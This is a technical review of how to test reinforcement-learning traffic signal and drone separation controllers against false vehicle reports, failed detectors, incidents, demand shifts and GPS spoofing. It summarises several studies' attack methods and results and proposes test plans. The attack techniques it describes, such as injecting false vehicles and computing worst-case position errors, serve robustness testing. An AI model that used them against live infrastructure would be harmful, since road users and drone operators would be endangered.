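Saleh and colleagues tested false vehicle reports on a single PPO agent controlling a simulated copy of a real junction in Cologne. The agent chooses one of eight phases every ten seconds, and when the phase changes, the first three seconds are amber. Its 16 inputs are the queue length and the first car's waiting time on each of eight lanes, all taken from vehicle reports. The researchers froze the policy after training. Without an attack, the average waiting time was 5.3 seconds, compared with 38.9 seconds under a fixed-time plan, so the controller performed well before it was attacked.

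The table gives average waiting times in seconds. In every attack except the one in the last row, the attacker only adds false vehicles to the two queues on one approach. The two right-hand columns are for the smaller budget of ten false vehicles per lane.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | All vehicles, 10 per lane | All vehicles, 20 per lane | Attacker's approach | Other three approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
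| None | – | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Random additions | Nothing | 9.8 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 9.2 |
| Largest allowed addition at every decision | Nothing | 17.5 | 28.4 | 2.1 | 18.3 |
| Substitute network | One approach and the signal phases | 15.4 | 27.2 | 1.7 | 14.8 |
| Substitute network | All approaches and the signal phases | 16.7 | 26.7 | – | – |
| White-box, realizable changes | The policy's weights | 17.0 | – | – | – |
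| White-box, any changes | The policy's weights | 56.4 | – | – | – |

The white-box rows come from a separate set of ten runs, and most of the other rows come from eight runs. The figure for all vehicles can exceed both approach figures because it covers every vehicle in the simulated network, while the approach figures cover only vehicles on the eight controlled lanes.

An attacker who knew nothing about the controller did as much damage as one who could read its weights. A longer reported queue gets more green time, so an attacker who uses the weights to calculate the false report also raises both queues to the limit.

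Knowledge of the network may still help an attacker. The attacks that used a network's gradients were designed to find the report most likely to change the next phase, not the series of reports that would cause the most delay over the next ten minutes. The crude rule slightly outdid them, so they evidently had not found the worst case. Saleh and colleagues did not test an attacker trained on total waiting time, like the one that Irfan and colleagues built. Such an attacker might learn to time its reports and do more harm.

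They also describe random additions as a failure, even though these nearly doubled the average wait. Random additions may have done less harm only because they added fewer false vehicles. If the random amounts were spread evenly between zero and the limit, a limit of twenty would add about ten false vehicles per lane on average. The wait at that limit was 16.2 seconds, close to the 17.5 seconds from adding a constant ten. On that reading, the amount of false traffic matters much more than its pattern.

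### Too much green for one approach

False reports could delay traffic by making the signal switch back and forth, which wastes time on amber, or by making it hold a green on one approach while the others wait. These problems need different remedies, but the average wait does not distinguish them.

Saleh and colleagues therefore recorded what the signal did. Before the attack, the agent changed phase at 82% of its decisions. Each change uses three seconds out of ten for amber, so amber took up 0.82 × 0.3, or about 25% of the time. With ten false vehicles per lane, the agent changed phase at only 54% of its decisions and amber fell to 16% of the time, so the junction wasted less time than before the attack.

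The attack raised the attacker's approach from 46% of the green time to 66%, taking time from phases that do not serve that approach. With twenty false vehicles per lane, its share reached 72%. A longer minimum green, a common remedy for excessive switching, would not correct this misallocation.

The attacker gained almost nothing from the extra green time. Drivers on that approach had waited only 2.2 seconds before the attack, and their best result, a 1.1-second wait under random additions, saved them about a second. In Monaco, cheating saved the colluding drivers 14 of the 15 seconds they had been waiting. A selfish driver therefore has more reason to cheat where traffic is already bad, but someone who wants to cause disruption can do so almost anywhere.

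A tester should report the added seconds as well as the ratio of the average wait to its normal value, because the ratio alone can make a quiet junction look far more vulnerable than a busy one. Twenty false vehicles per lane added about 18 seconds to the average wait both when demand was 20% lower and when it was 20% higher. The normal waits were 2.9 and 8.3 seconds, so the average wait rose to 7.1 times its normal value at the lower demand and 3.2 times at the higher.

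### How far the Cologne result carries

Training is partly a matter of chance, so two controllers trained by the same recipe can react differently to the same attack. Saleh and colleagues trained five more from different random starts. With ten false vehicles per lane, the average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, and the individual results ranged from 10.0 to 13.3. All five got worse, which is good evidence that the weakness is not peculiar to one controller. But the controller in the table, at 15.4 seconds under the same attack, did worse than any of them. (The paper's list of limitations states that every result comes from one trained controller, which does not fit with this test.)

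An agency that tests five controllers and then lets the supplier retrain has learned little about the worst controller it might receive. If training runs are independent, the next controller has a one in six chance of being more vulnerable than all five already tested.

A bigger uncertainty is whether an attacker could get enough credentials. If the roadside equipment accepted only one vehicle per credential, the attacker in Cologne would need twenty credentials at once, ten for each of two lanes, even for the smaller budget. The lowest budget the researchers tried was four vehicles per lane, so they did not test a lone driver who adds one false vehicle.

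A rule of one vehicle per credential may not last, though. Under *cooperative perception*, a connected vehicle also reports the other vehicles that its sensors detect, which helps while many cars have no transmitter. Li, Zhu and Feng (2025), in *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception*, trained an attacker to create one false vehicle and the traffic it had supposedly detected, so that a single identity could add many cars. The attack raised average delay under a learned signal controller by 62.5%, a figure that is not comparable with the Cologne results because those measure waiting time.

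The Cologne controller also accepted all vehicle reports and had no road detectors to check them against. Even a simple plausibility check might reject twenty cars that appear within ten seconds and never leave on green, although an attacker who knew about the check could add the false cars slowly. A junction without these defences is a reasonable place to start testing, but an agency should not expect the same figures from a junction with working detectors.

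### Does coordination contain the damage or spread it?

A test at a single junction cannot show how an attack affects neighbouring junctions. The damage could spread in several ways, the most physical of which is a queue that grows back to the junction behind it. A car in a queue takes up about 7.5 metres, so a 150-metre road holds about 20 cars per lane. If an attack makes five more cars per lane arrive each minute than leave, the road fills in four minutes, and the upstream signal then gives green to cars that cannot move. A 700-metre road would take almost 19 minutes to fill under the same attack, so a short test on a corridor with widely spaced junctions could miss the effect completely.

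Agents that exchange queue lengths can spread false ones, but the exchange could also help them spot false reports. If a junction reports that it released 6 cars and its neighbour then receives reports of 26, a well-trained agent might discount the extra 20. This depends on whether its training included false reports.

The published network studies do not settle the matter. Qu and colleagues show that 30 communicating signals were vulnerable to colluding vehicles, but they report citywide averages, not results for each junction. The signals that the colluders passed may therefore have accounted for all the harm.

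Al Mallah, Halabi and Farooq (2020), in *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems*, used false vehicles to attack three learned signals in a simulated grid. Without an attack, the average waiting time per trip around the three junctions was 154 seconds with ordinary actuated control and about 102 with the learned signals. The attack added about 98 seconds, raising the learned signals' average to roughly 200, well above the figure for actuated control without an attack. In a separate simulation of central Montréal with actuated signals, an attack on one junction delayed drivers by about 23 seconds each, and an attack on three neighbouring junctions delayed them by about 34.

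The attacker targeted all three junctions directly, and the three signals did not coordinate, so the rise from 23 to 34 seconds is not evidence that damage spread through a network. The size of the effects is also uncertain. Al Mallah and colleagues inserted their false vehicles into SUMO as cars and left them out of the averages, but they describe no step to stop these cars from blocking real traffic, a problem that Irfan and colleagues later identified.

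*Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs* (Stern and Kiani, 2026), funded by the US Department of Transportation, simulates four junctions in Hennepin County, Minnesota, with real demand data and an independent deep Q-learning agent at each. The attacker adds a random number of vehicles, averaging from about one to about five, to the counts for a randomly chosen phase at every junction. The number of stopped vehicles rose as the attack grew stronger, though the results appear only as graphs. The off-peak results are more informative because peak-hour demand was so high that queues kept growing under every controller, with or without an attack.

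Even those results may reflect the training as much as the attack. The agents trained for ten runs of 200 steps, or about 100 minutes of traffic at three seconds a step. Song and colleagues, in the corridor study from Bristol, used nearly 58 days of traffic. A policy trained on only 100 minutes may react badly to any unfamiliar vehicle count, whether or not it is false. Stern and Kiani attacked all four junctions at once and left the question of how the effects spread through larger networks to future work.

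Stern and Kiani's one result on coordination is that agents trained on rewards from their own junction and its immediate neighbours left fewer vehicles stopped than agents trained on a reward for the whole network. They attribute this to noise from distant junctions. The result suggests that sharing rewards more widely is not always better. But they ran the comparison at a noise setting of 0.11, far below the 1 to 5 of their main attacks, so it hardly tests resistance to false reports.

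Two other studies attack networks of signals. In *Stealthy Black-Box Attack With Dynamic Threshold Against MARL-Based Traffic Signal Control System*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attack several learned signals without access to their weights. Their attacker saves a limited number of changes for the moments when a wrong decision should do the most harm, and the researchers report a significant loss of performance in SUMO. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) use a substitute model to design false vehicle trajectories, which they send into a network of signals.

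Saleh and colleagues rebuilt the core of both methods for their single junction. The method modelled on Liu's raised the average wait to 15.2 seconds with ten false vehicles per lane, about the same as their own method. The one modelled on Ren's acted so rarely that it had no measurable effect. Neither result shows how well the original methods work, because the rebuilt versions had only one signal to attack and the threshold for choosing when to attack needed retuning.

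A tester can answer the question with a fairly simple experiment. Attack one junction, $k$, and measure the change in average waiting time at every other junction, $j$:

$$\Delta_j = W_j(\text{attack at } k) - W_j(\text{no attack}), \qquad j \neq k$$

The next step is to repeat the experiment with a second team that trained without messages. If the values of $\Delta_j$ are smaller for the team that communicates, coordination contains the damage, and if they are larger, coordination spreads it. The second team needs its own training because cutting the first team's messages would test how it copes with lost data, which is a different fault.

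### What to run first

The first and crudest test should add the largest believable number of false vehicles to one approach at every decision, then repeat this for each approach in turn. It requires no access to the policy and no attack software, and in Cologne it did as much harm as any other realizable attack. If a controller fails, it needs no further attack testing until someone has changed the controller or its data checks.

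The budgets should include the number of vehicles that a single credential can add, since an ordinary driver could attempt that attack. For a corridor with 16 approaches, three budgets, three levels of demand and eight random traffic patterns, the test takes 16 × 3 × 3 × 8 = 1,152 runs, plus 24 without an attack. Repeating the test for five separately trained teams brings the total to 5,880 runs. If a run takes one minute, a computer with 32 cores finishes in about three hours.

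Only a controller that passes is worth testing with the two more demanding searches. The first is a white-box search limited to realizable changes, and the second trains an attacker to maximise the longest wait over a whole run. The Cologne study did not include the second, which could expose a controller that withstands constant false traffic but not well-timed bursts.

Each run should produce the following measures for every approach, with and without the attack.

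| Measure | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Longest wait, including cars still queuing at the end | Whether the controller meets a limit such as 180 seconds; the averages from Cologne cannot show this |
| Average wait | Who pays for the attack and who gains from it |
| Share of green time | Too much green for one approach |
| Share of decisions that change the phase, and time lost to amber (for the whole junction) | Excessive switching |
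| Longest queue, as a share of the road's length | Whether the queue is about to block the next junction |
| Cars that could not enter the simulation because the road was full | Delay that the other measures leave out |

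## Testing signals against faulty detectors, incidents and the gap between simulator and street

The attacks in the last section changed the data but left everything else as it was in training. On a real street, detectors cover less road than simulated ones, signals take longer to change, drivers brake and accelerate differently, and the agency may care about things that the reward left out. A learned controller can fail for any of these reasons without an attack.

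Al Rafi and colleagues sort these differences by where they enter the control loop:

$$o_t = h(s_t), \qquad \tilde{a}_t = g(a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim T(s_t, \tilde{a}_t), \qquad r_t = R(s_t, \tilde{a}_t, s_{t+1})$$

The detectors $h$ turn the true state $s_t$ into an observation $o_t$. The signal equipment $g$ turns the requested action $a_t$ into the action it carries out, $\tilde{a}_t$. The traffic then responds according to the transition function $T$, and the reward function $R$ scores the result. A simulator has its own version of each, and a mismatch with the street in $h$, $g$, $T$ or $R$ is an observation, action, transition or reward gap, respectively.

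Their benchmark, *Sim2Signal*, released in September 2026, creates these gaps one at a time in 33 settings and tests 18 methods of reducing them. It covers ten road networks from five places: Tempe and Bullhead City in Arizona, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. Each place has one network with a single junction and one with 3 to 16 junctions. The two base controllers are DQN, which uses deep Q-learning, and PressLight, a similar learner whose reward comes from max-pressure control.

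The controllers train in one simulator, CityFlow, and then run in a second, SUMO, which stands in for the "real" environment. None of the losses was therefore measured on a street, but the setup lets the researchers change one thing at a time. Even after they calibrated the two simulators against each other, and with no gap added, average travel time differed by 0.3 to 19 seconds, so a loss of that size means little.

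The table gives the median rise in average travel time for DQN with no mitigation, across all networks and settings in each group. With no gap, the average trip took 30 to 355 seconds, depending on the network.

| Gap | What changes | Settings | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation, all settings | The four kinds of detector trouble below | 16 | 183 s |
| Shorter detection zone | Detectors see only the last 10 to 100 metres before the stop line | 4 | 322 s |
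| Noise | Random errors in vehicle counts, with a standard deviation of 3 to 20 | 4 | 102 s |
| Failed detectors | Each lane's detector has a 5% to 70% chance of reading zero throughout | 4 | 69 s |
| All three together | Milder levels of each | 4 | 252 s |
| Action, delay | A requested phase starts 20 to 60 seconds late | 4 | At least 322 s |
| Action, signal rules | The equipment refuses some phase changes | 5 | Among the lowest |
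| Transition | Cars respond as if heavily loaded, or in rain or snow | 4 | 76 s |
| Reward | The agency scores emissions, safety or fairness | 4 | Not measured in seconds |

Delay has the highest median of any group, which is why its figure must be at least the 322 seconds for short detection zones.

### Detectors that work and detectors that fail

The largest observation loss comes from working detectors that cover less of the lane than the agent observed in training, when it counted vehicles along the whole lane. A real detector loop covers between a few metres and about 35, and a video detector covers about 60. The median loss was 133 seconds with detectors that reached 50 metres and 343 seconds with detectors that reached 20. A 20-metre zone holds fewer than three queuing cars, so the agent receives almost the same count for a queue of three as for a queue of thirty. An engineer should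 put the site's real detectors into the simulator before testing anything else.

A failed detector that reads zero looks the same as an empty lane, so the agent may stop serving that lane. The overall median loss of 69 seconds understates the problem at high failure rates. The median was 47 seconds when each detector had a 5% chance of failing, 48 at 20%, 333 at 50% and 606 at 70%. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month survey of 2,263 motorway detectors in which 25% sent no data and the rest missed 29% of their measurements on average. The 20% setting is therefore close to ordinary conditions.

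Which detectors fail can matter more than how many. At four of the five single junctions, a 5% and a 20% chance of failure gave identical results, presumably because the same detectors failed in both cases. In the three-junction Cologne network, the loss fell from 77 seconds at 5% to 14 seconds at 20%. Each result rests on one random draw of failed detectors, so a tester should fail each detector in turn instead of relying on a percentage chance of failure.

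The results also depend on the controller. In the transition tests, the median loss was 76 seconds for DQN and 77 for PressLight. But at the single Bullhead City junction in simulated rain, DQN lost 2,029 seconds and PressLight lost 20. Only 95 vehicles finished their trips in an hour under DQN, compared with 1,303 under PressLight. Each controller was trained only once on each network, so DQN's poor result there may reflect bad luck in training more than a weakness of DQN itself.

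### Predicting through a delay

At signals that show drivers a countdown, a new phase can start only when the countdown ends. The agents in *Sim2Signal* decide every ten seconds, so with a 20-second countdown, two earlier decisions are always waiting to take effect.

Suppose a junction has two phases and no amber. Every ten seconds, three cars arrive north–south and one arrives east–west, and a green lets five cars through. The agent has already requested east–west twice.

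| Time | Green during the previous ten seconds | North–south queue | East–west queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | – | 6 | 14 |
| In 10 s | East–west, requested 20 s ago | 9 | 10 |
| In 20 s | East–west, requested 10 s ago | 12 | 6 |

An agent that responds to the current queues requests east–west green again, because 14 cars are waiting there and only 6 are waiting north–south. By the time that green starts, north–south has twice as many cars waiting as east–west. The agent keeps requesting east–west until it observes that the north–south queue is longer, and by then it has already requested two more east–west greens that have yet to start. The signal therefore alternates between giving too much green to east–west and too much to north–south.

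*Delay-aware prediction* chooses for the moment when the request will take effect. A method called Delayed-Q learns a model $f$ of how traffic responds to a phase, and runs the present state through the two waiting requests:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_{t-2}), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+2} = f(\hat{s}_{t+1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = \arg\max_a Q(\hat{s}_{t+2}, a)$$

In the example, it predicts queues of 12 and 6 and requests north–south. PRLight, a related method, predicts the traffic at the end of the countdown in one step.

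At the single Tempe junction, DQN lost 373 seconds when there was a 20-second delay. Delayed-Q reduced the loss to 24 seconds and PRLight to 32. Both methods assume a 20-second countdown, but when the true delay was 60 seconds they still reduced the loss from 607 seconds to 109 and 102, respectively. Training with the 20-second delay but without prediction only reduced the loss from 373 seconds to 366. An agent cannot work out which requests are waiting from queue lengths alone, however long it trains.

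The problem is not limited to learned controllers, since max-pressure control's average travel time at that junction also rose, from 152 seconds to 567. Whether delay ranks as the worst gap also depends on the levels chosen, and the benchmark includes no delay shorter than 20 seconds. The real delay may be much shorter at a junction without countdowns, so a tester should measure it.

### Estimating the change or training for variety

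*Domain randomisation* changes the simulator at random in every training run, in the hope that real street conditions will fall within the range covered. For detectors, Al Rafi and colleagues randomly chose a detection zone of 1 to 100 metres, a noise level of 1.5 to 5 and a failure chance of 10% to 30% for each run. They also tried four methods that compress the observation into a form meant to look the same whether or not the data are corrupted. All of these methods aim to make the policy insensitive to such changes.

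Methods that estimated what had changed generally recovered more of the lost performance than methods that made the policy less sensitive to the change. Delayed-Q estimates the future state, and the best method overall for the observation gap reconstructs the true counts before they reach the policy. This is probably because a policy trained to rely less on every count also relies less on the accurate ones, whereas an estimator corrects the input without changing a good policy.

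Estimation requires relevant information, however. An agent knows its own past requests, so it has most of the information it needs to compensate for a delay, but a detector stuck at zero provides no information about its lane. This helps explain why the severity of a gap did not predict how much mitigation could recover. Delay was the worst gap and among the most recoverable, while dead detectors caused the smallest observation loss, which mitigation often made worse.

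The pattern has exceptions. In the transition tests, estimating how cars follow one another reduced DQN's median loss from 76 seconds to 43, and domain randomisation reduced it to 46. For refused phase changes, the best results came from combining domain randomisation with action masking, which removes forbidden phases before the policy selects one.

Domain randomisation can either reduce or increase the loss when detectors fail. When all three kinds of problem occurred together, it reduced DQN's median loss from 252 seconds to 65, slightly better than the 74 achieved by rebuilding the counts. Its advantage over rebuilding was larger with PressLight, where the losses were 40 and 75 seconds. But when only the detectors failed, domain randomisation raised DQN's median loss from 69 seconds to 265.

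The training range probably explains this. The combined tests fall almost entirely within it, but the randomised policy never trained with a dead detector beside one that was accurate and covered the whole lane, because every training run included noise and a shortened zone. A developer who uses domain randomisation therefore has to train on the likely combinations of faults, including the case with no faults.

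The recovery figures are also optimistic, because for most gaps the researchers tested up to 100 versions of each treated controller in the "real" environment and averaged the best five. No agency could choose a controller that way on a working street. The cases where treatment failed are more convincing, because it failed despite this advantage.

### When the agency values something else

To study the reward gap, Al Rafi and colleagues trained controllers on their usual rewards, then tested them on objectives not used in training. They measured *regret*, the difference between a controller's score and that of a reference controller trained directly on the true objective. Every untreated controller scored below the reference. Only a method that estimated the hidden weights of the true objective from short trial deployments reduced regret, but the comparison was uneven because this method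 could keep the original policy if it found nothing better. Two alternatives without that option did worse than no treatment.

The benchmark also shows how a poorly written objective can reward a bad outcome. Its first fairness score compared the number of vehicles served from each approach. Gridlock scored well because every approach had equally few vehicles served, so the researchers added a penalty for waiting time.

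The safety objective penalizes near-crashes and, less heavily, queues. At the single Cologne junction, the PressLight reference controller trained on this objective had fewer near-crashes than the ordinary controller, but it let through only 1,001 vehicles in an hour, compared with 1,995 for the ordinary controller. Average travel time rose from 57 seconds to 371. An agency that adopts such a safety score needs to set a separate minimum for the traffic served.

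### Blocked lanes

An incident changes both the road and how drivers behave. In the simulations by Nguyen and colleagues, drivers may learn of a blocked lane from the radio, roadside signs or their phones, or by seeing the queue. Some then change route. The others slow to about 8 kilometres per hour near the obstruction and try to change lanes early. The values used to model this behaviour are largely assumptions, because suitable data on drivers do not exist.

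The table gives average travel times in seconds, first without incidents and then with two random incidents per simulated hour. The last four controllers are teams of learning agents.

| Controller | Cologne, 3 junctions | Artificial grid, 16 junctions | Ingolstadt, 21 junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 76 → 117 | 205 → 214 | 295 → 309 |
| Greedy (serves the most approaching vehicles) | 135 → 158 | 145 → 161 | 302 → 334 |
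| Max-pressure | 129 → 190 | 160 → 182 | 551 → 551 |
| Independent deep Q-learning | 92 → 150 | 146 → 192 | 243 → 263 |
| Independent PPO | 115 → 190 | 224 → 271 | 310 → 337 |
| MPLight (one shared policy, based on pressure) | 111 → 179 | 160 → 187 | 285 → 307 |
| FMA2C (regional managers direct local agents) | 88 → 127 | 216 → 234 | 253 → 282 |

No controller was best everywhere. Independent deep Q-learning remained the best controller in Ingolstadt. On the grid, a simple greedy rule beat every learner once incidents occurred, and in Cologne a fixed plan beat every learner even without incidents. The learners' results come from their best period of training, so a finished controller may do worse.

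Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training with incidents did not help in many cases, and suggest that agents adapted too closely to the incidents they had seen. The agents also receive no information that a lane is blocked, so a queue behind a crash looks like any other long queue, and a green light for it may let no vehicles through.

Their numbers are less discouraging than that conclusion. They publish an index of how far each policy's travel time rose between training and testing. Applying it to the training times implies that FMA2C handled incidents better on all five networks when it had trained with them. In an eight-junction Cologne network, for instance, travel time works out at about 176 seconds with incident training and 289 without. Results for the other two controllers in this test were mixed. I would therefore include incidents in training but not accept such training as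 evidence of robustness.

Letting the agents keep learning after deployment is a possible remedy, but on a real street drivers would face delays while the agents adapted. When incidents began on the grid, average travel time under independent deep Q-learning jumped from about 150 seconds to nearly 400, then recovered unevenly over the next 100 simulated hours.

### Unfamiliar demand

Traffic can also change when nothing is broken or blocked. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* describes a single PPO agent at a hypothetical junction in SUMO. The agent works with the full eight-phase structure of a US signal controller, including its minimum greens and clearance times. The baseline, actuated control, is strong because engineering software had optimised its timings for each test pattern.

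The researchers trained one version of the controller on a single demand pattern and another on three. Both versions reduced average delay for all eight movements, by between 11% and 32%, on a pattern they had both seen in training. The version trained on three patterns performed almost as well as the other, but its training took about 1,250 simulated hours to settle instead of 500.

They then tried patterns that neither version had seen, and measured how much each differed from the training patterns on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. On the pattern that was hardest for the first version, with a difference of 0.603, that version caused more delay than actuated control for eastbound traffic going straight or turning left. The version trained on three patterns still beat actuated control for most movements, but did slightly worse on two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour. Since the reward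 counts total delay, serving a turn that few drivers use does little to improve it.

The second version also had an easier test, because one of its three training patterns differed from the hardest pattern by only 0.349. Its success supports training on varied demand, but does not show how it would handle a pattern far from all its training patterns. A tester should therefore report the distance from the test pattern to the *nearest* training pattern.

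### A test plan

The losses in *Sim2Signal* varied so much between networks that a good result on a public benchmark cannot replace a test on the site's own roads. The plan below uses the hypothetical corridor of four junctions and 16 detectors from earlier sections. Each test should cover a quiet hour and the busiest hour, because congested networks tended to have the largest losses.

| Disturbance | Levels | What to look for |
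|---|---|---|
| None, in a second simulator | Same roads, demand and signal plan | The size of loss that is too small to interpret |
| Detection zone | The range of each installed detector, then 20 metres | Long queues that the agent treats as short ones |
| Failed detectors | Each of the 16, then all 120 pairs, then 200 random draws of four; stuck at zero and stuck at "occupied" | Longest wait on each approach |
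| Count errors | The error measured on site, then twice that | Needless phase changes |
| Delay | The measured delay, then 10 and 20 seconds more; the full countdown where there is one | Greens that arrive after the queue has gone |
| Signal rules | The site's complete signal program | Share of requests that the equipment refuses |
| Driving behaviour | Rain and snow | Vehicles served per hour |
| Blocked lane | One lane on each road in turn, for 10 and 30 minutes, with and without drivers changing route | Queues that reach the next junction |
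| Demand | Patterns left out of training, each at 20% below and above its normal volume | Long waits on little-used turns |
| Combinations | The two worst detectors, the longest delay and snow | Gridlock that no single test produced |

A detector stuck at zero still sends data, so the earlier requirement to leave learned control when two detectors fall silent would not protect the corridor from it. The detector tests are therefore the most urgent. They cover 137 cases, made up of the case with every detector working, 16 single failures and 120 pairs. Running each case with eight traffic patterns and five trained teams, as in the test for false vehicle reports, takes 5,480 runs, or about three hours of computing, for each kind of failure and each hour of demand.

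Every baseline should be tested under the same disturbance as the learned controller. The main baseline is the actuated controller already on the street, with its current timings. Testing the same actuated controller with timings optimised for the test demand shows whether retiming it would bring the same benefit for less money. The comparison should also include a fixed-time plan, because detector failures cannot affect it.

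The learner should meet the absolute limits, such as the 180-second longest wait, and also be compared with these baselines under each disturbance. Suppose its average travel time is 100 seconds on a normal day and 150 with a dead detector, while actuated control takes 140 and 160. The dead detector adds 50 seconds under the learner and only 20 under actuated control, but drivers are still better off with the learner. If a second dead detector raises the averages to 400 seconds under the learner and 175 under actuated control, the agency knows that the learner can tolerate one failure and that another controller should take over after the second.

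## Testing drone separation against false position data

A faulty satellite receiver on one drone can mislead every drone nearby, whereas a faulty road detector mostly misleads the agent at its own junction. Air traffic controllers can check an airliner's position by radar, but traffic systems for small drones rely on *cooperative surveillance*, in which each drone calculates its position from satellite signals, usually those of the Global Positioning System (GPS), and broadcasts it to the others. A learned controller then has only satellite positions to work from, its own and its neighbours'. If something disturbs reception across a district, every position can be wrong at once, leaving the controller no reliable position to check the others against.

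Tall buildings cause such errors without an attacker, because signals bounce off walls and arrive late. An attacker can cause them by *spoofing*, which means transmitting false satellite signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position. (Jamming only drowns the signals out, so the drone loses its position instead of trusting a false one.)

### A broadcast meant for identification

In the United States, the obvious source of shared positions is Remote ID, which works like an electronic number plate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Minimum message elements broadcast by remote identification broadcast modules*, an add-on module must broadcast its serial number and the drone's latitude, longitude, altitude, velocity and takeoff location. The Federal Aviation Administration rule that set up the system, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), dropped a proposed requirement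 to report over a network as well, so a drone must be within radio range to receive the data.

ASTM's *Standard Specification for Remote ID and Tracking* (2022) describes the purpose of Remote ID as identifying drones and holding their pilots accountable. It also presents the system as a step towards flights beyond the pilot's sight, but keeping drones apart requires far more accuracy than identifying them.

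The rules for drones with built-in Remote ID, which CustomsMobile reproduces, require the reported position to be within 100 feet (30 metres) of the true one with 95% probability. Even when two drones are both within this limit, the distance calculated from their reports can be wrong by up to 61 metres. If errors are independent, there is a 40% chance at any moment that at least one drone in a fleet of ten is outside the limit. Receivers are often much more accurate under open sky, but a controller that relies on these messages cannot assume more accuracy than the rule requires.

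A false position can bring the two crossing drones from the first section too close together. A is 600 metres from the crossing point and B is 560. With accurate data, A slows down because B is nearer, and they pass 144 metres apart. If B's receiver places it 50 metres behind its true position, B broadcasts that it is 610 metres away, so A appears to be nearer. A holds its speed of 20 metres per second and B slows to 15. According to their data, they will pass 128 metres apart, but they actually pass 88 metres apart, which is within the 100-metre limit for a near mid-air collision. Both drones have the same wrong position for B because both rely on B's receiver.

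### Calculating the worst false picture

In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) trained a team of many drones to cope with such errors, but only in simulation. The drones are modelled on Amazon's MK30 and fly two routes of about 10 kilometres that cross once and later merge. New drones enter each route at random intervals of at least 30 seconds. Every drone runs a copy of the same policy, which can slow the drone by 2.57 metres per second (5 knots), hold its speed, or accelerate it by the same amount.

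Each agent's picture of the traffic is a matrix:

$$S = \begin{bmatrix} x_0 & y_0 & \psi_0 & v_0 & d_0 & u_0 \\ x_1 & y_1 & \psi_1 & v_1 & d_1 & u_1 \\ \vdots & \vdots & \vdots & \vdots & \vdots & \vdots \\ x_m & y_m & \psi_m & v_m & d_m & u_m \end{bmatrix}$$

The top row of the matrix describes the drone itself, and the other rows describe up to five neighbours within 500 metres. Each row holds a position $(x, y)$, a heading $\psi$, a speed $v$, the distance $d$ to the destination and the previous action $u$. With five neighbours, the matrix has 36 entries.

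At each one-second step, the agent receives the true matrix with probability $1-R$. With probability $R$, it receives a false matrix $\Xi$ (the Greek letter xi), in which no entry differs from the truth by more than a set bound:

$$|\Xi_{ij} - S_{ij}| \le \kappa_{ij}$$

The bounds are 60 metres for each position coordinate, 2 metres per second for speed and 5 degrees for heading. Zongo and colleagues based the position bound on reported errors of 10 to 60 metres in city streets.

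The reward depends on the drones' true positions, because these determine whether drones collide. The agent loses nothing for a neighbour more than 500 metres away. The penalty grows to 0.08 as the distance shrinks to 100 metres, and below that the agent loses a further 1 point. The agent also receives a small penalty for changing speed. A simulator can calculate this reward because it has the true positions, which a real fleet would not have.

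To find the worst false matrix, Zongo and colleagues use the value function $V(S)$, the critic's estimate of the future reward from state $S$. Their attacker chooses the $\Xi$ with the lowest value. A full search at every step would be slow, so they approximate $V$ near the true state by a straight line. If $\delta = \Xi - S$ is the change and $g_{ij}$ is the slope of $V$ with respect to entry $ij$, then

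$$V(\Xi) \approx V(S) + \sum_{i,j} g_{ij}\,\delta_{ij}$$

Each term in the sum depends on only one entry, so the attacker can minimise each term separately. Where the slope is positive, the attacker lowers the entry as far as the bound allows, and where it is negative, the attacker raises it. In both cases, the term becomes $-\kappa_{ij}|g_{ij}|$. The worst matrix and the loss of value are therefore

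$$\Xi^{*} = S - \kappa \odot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla V(S)), \qquad V(S) - V(\Xi^{*}) \approx \sum_{i,j} \kappa_{ij}\,|g_{ij}|$$

where $\nabla V$ is the matrix of slopes and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries.

Suppose only one drone's position can change, the slopes are 0.4 per metre for $x$ and −0.2 per metre for $y$, and the bounds are 30 metres for $x$ and 10 metres for $y$. The attacker shifts the position by (−30, +10) metres, and the estimated loss is 30 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.2 = 14.

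The straight line is only an approximation. If $L$ limits how fast the slopes can change from place to place, the error in the estimated worst value is at most

$$\frac{L}{2}\,\lVert\kappa\rVert^2 = \frac{L}{2}\sum_{i,j}\kappa_{ij}^2$$

With $L = 0.001$, the limit in the example is 0.0005 × (30² + 10²) = 0.5, so the true worst loss is between 13.5 and 14.5. Doubling both bounds doubles the estimated loss to 28 but quadruples the possible error to 2, so the formula is most reliable when the bounds are small.

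Zongo and colleagues point out that this guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the network in the study. The network's value function consists of flat pieces joined at edges, where the slope changes abruptly, so no finite $L$ exists. The error limit then becomes $G\lVert\kappa\rVert$, where $G$ is the largest change of slope within the allowed region. If the whole region lies in one piece, the formula is exact. Shifting six drones by up to 60 metres in each direction could easily cross many edges, so a tester should also run a search that takes small steps and recalculates the slopes after each one.

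### What training on false positions achieved

Zongo and colleagues first trained an ordinary policy on accurate data, then a robust policy on data corrupted by the formula, with $R$ ranging from 0 to 0.5. They added two penalties to the robust policy's training, one for acting differently on the true and false versions of the same scene and one for departing from the ordinary policy on accurate data.

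The robust policy needed both penalties. Without the second, it had many near mid-air collisions even on accurate data, perhaps because a policy can satisfy the first penalty by ignoring its observations. Without the first, its safety record worsened sharply once $R$ passed about 0.5.

Each test covered 100 simulated episodes. The ordinary policy had almost no near mid-air collisions up to an $R$ of about 0.25, but the number then rose steeply to about 18 per episode at 0.95. The robust policy had almost none up to about 0.35 and about 5 per episode at 0.95. With accurate data, the robust policy was no less safe than the ordinary one.

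This is good evidence that training on false positions can help a team of drones, but weaker evidence that the team is safe at $R = 0.35$. Even 100 episodes without a near mid-air collision would only support a rate below about 3% per episode.

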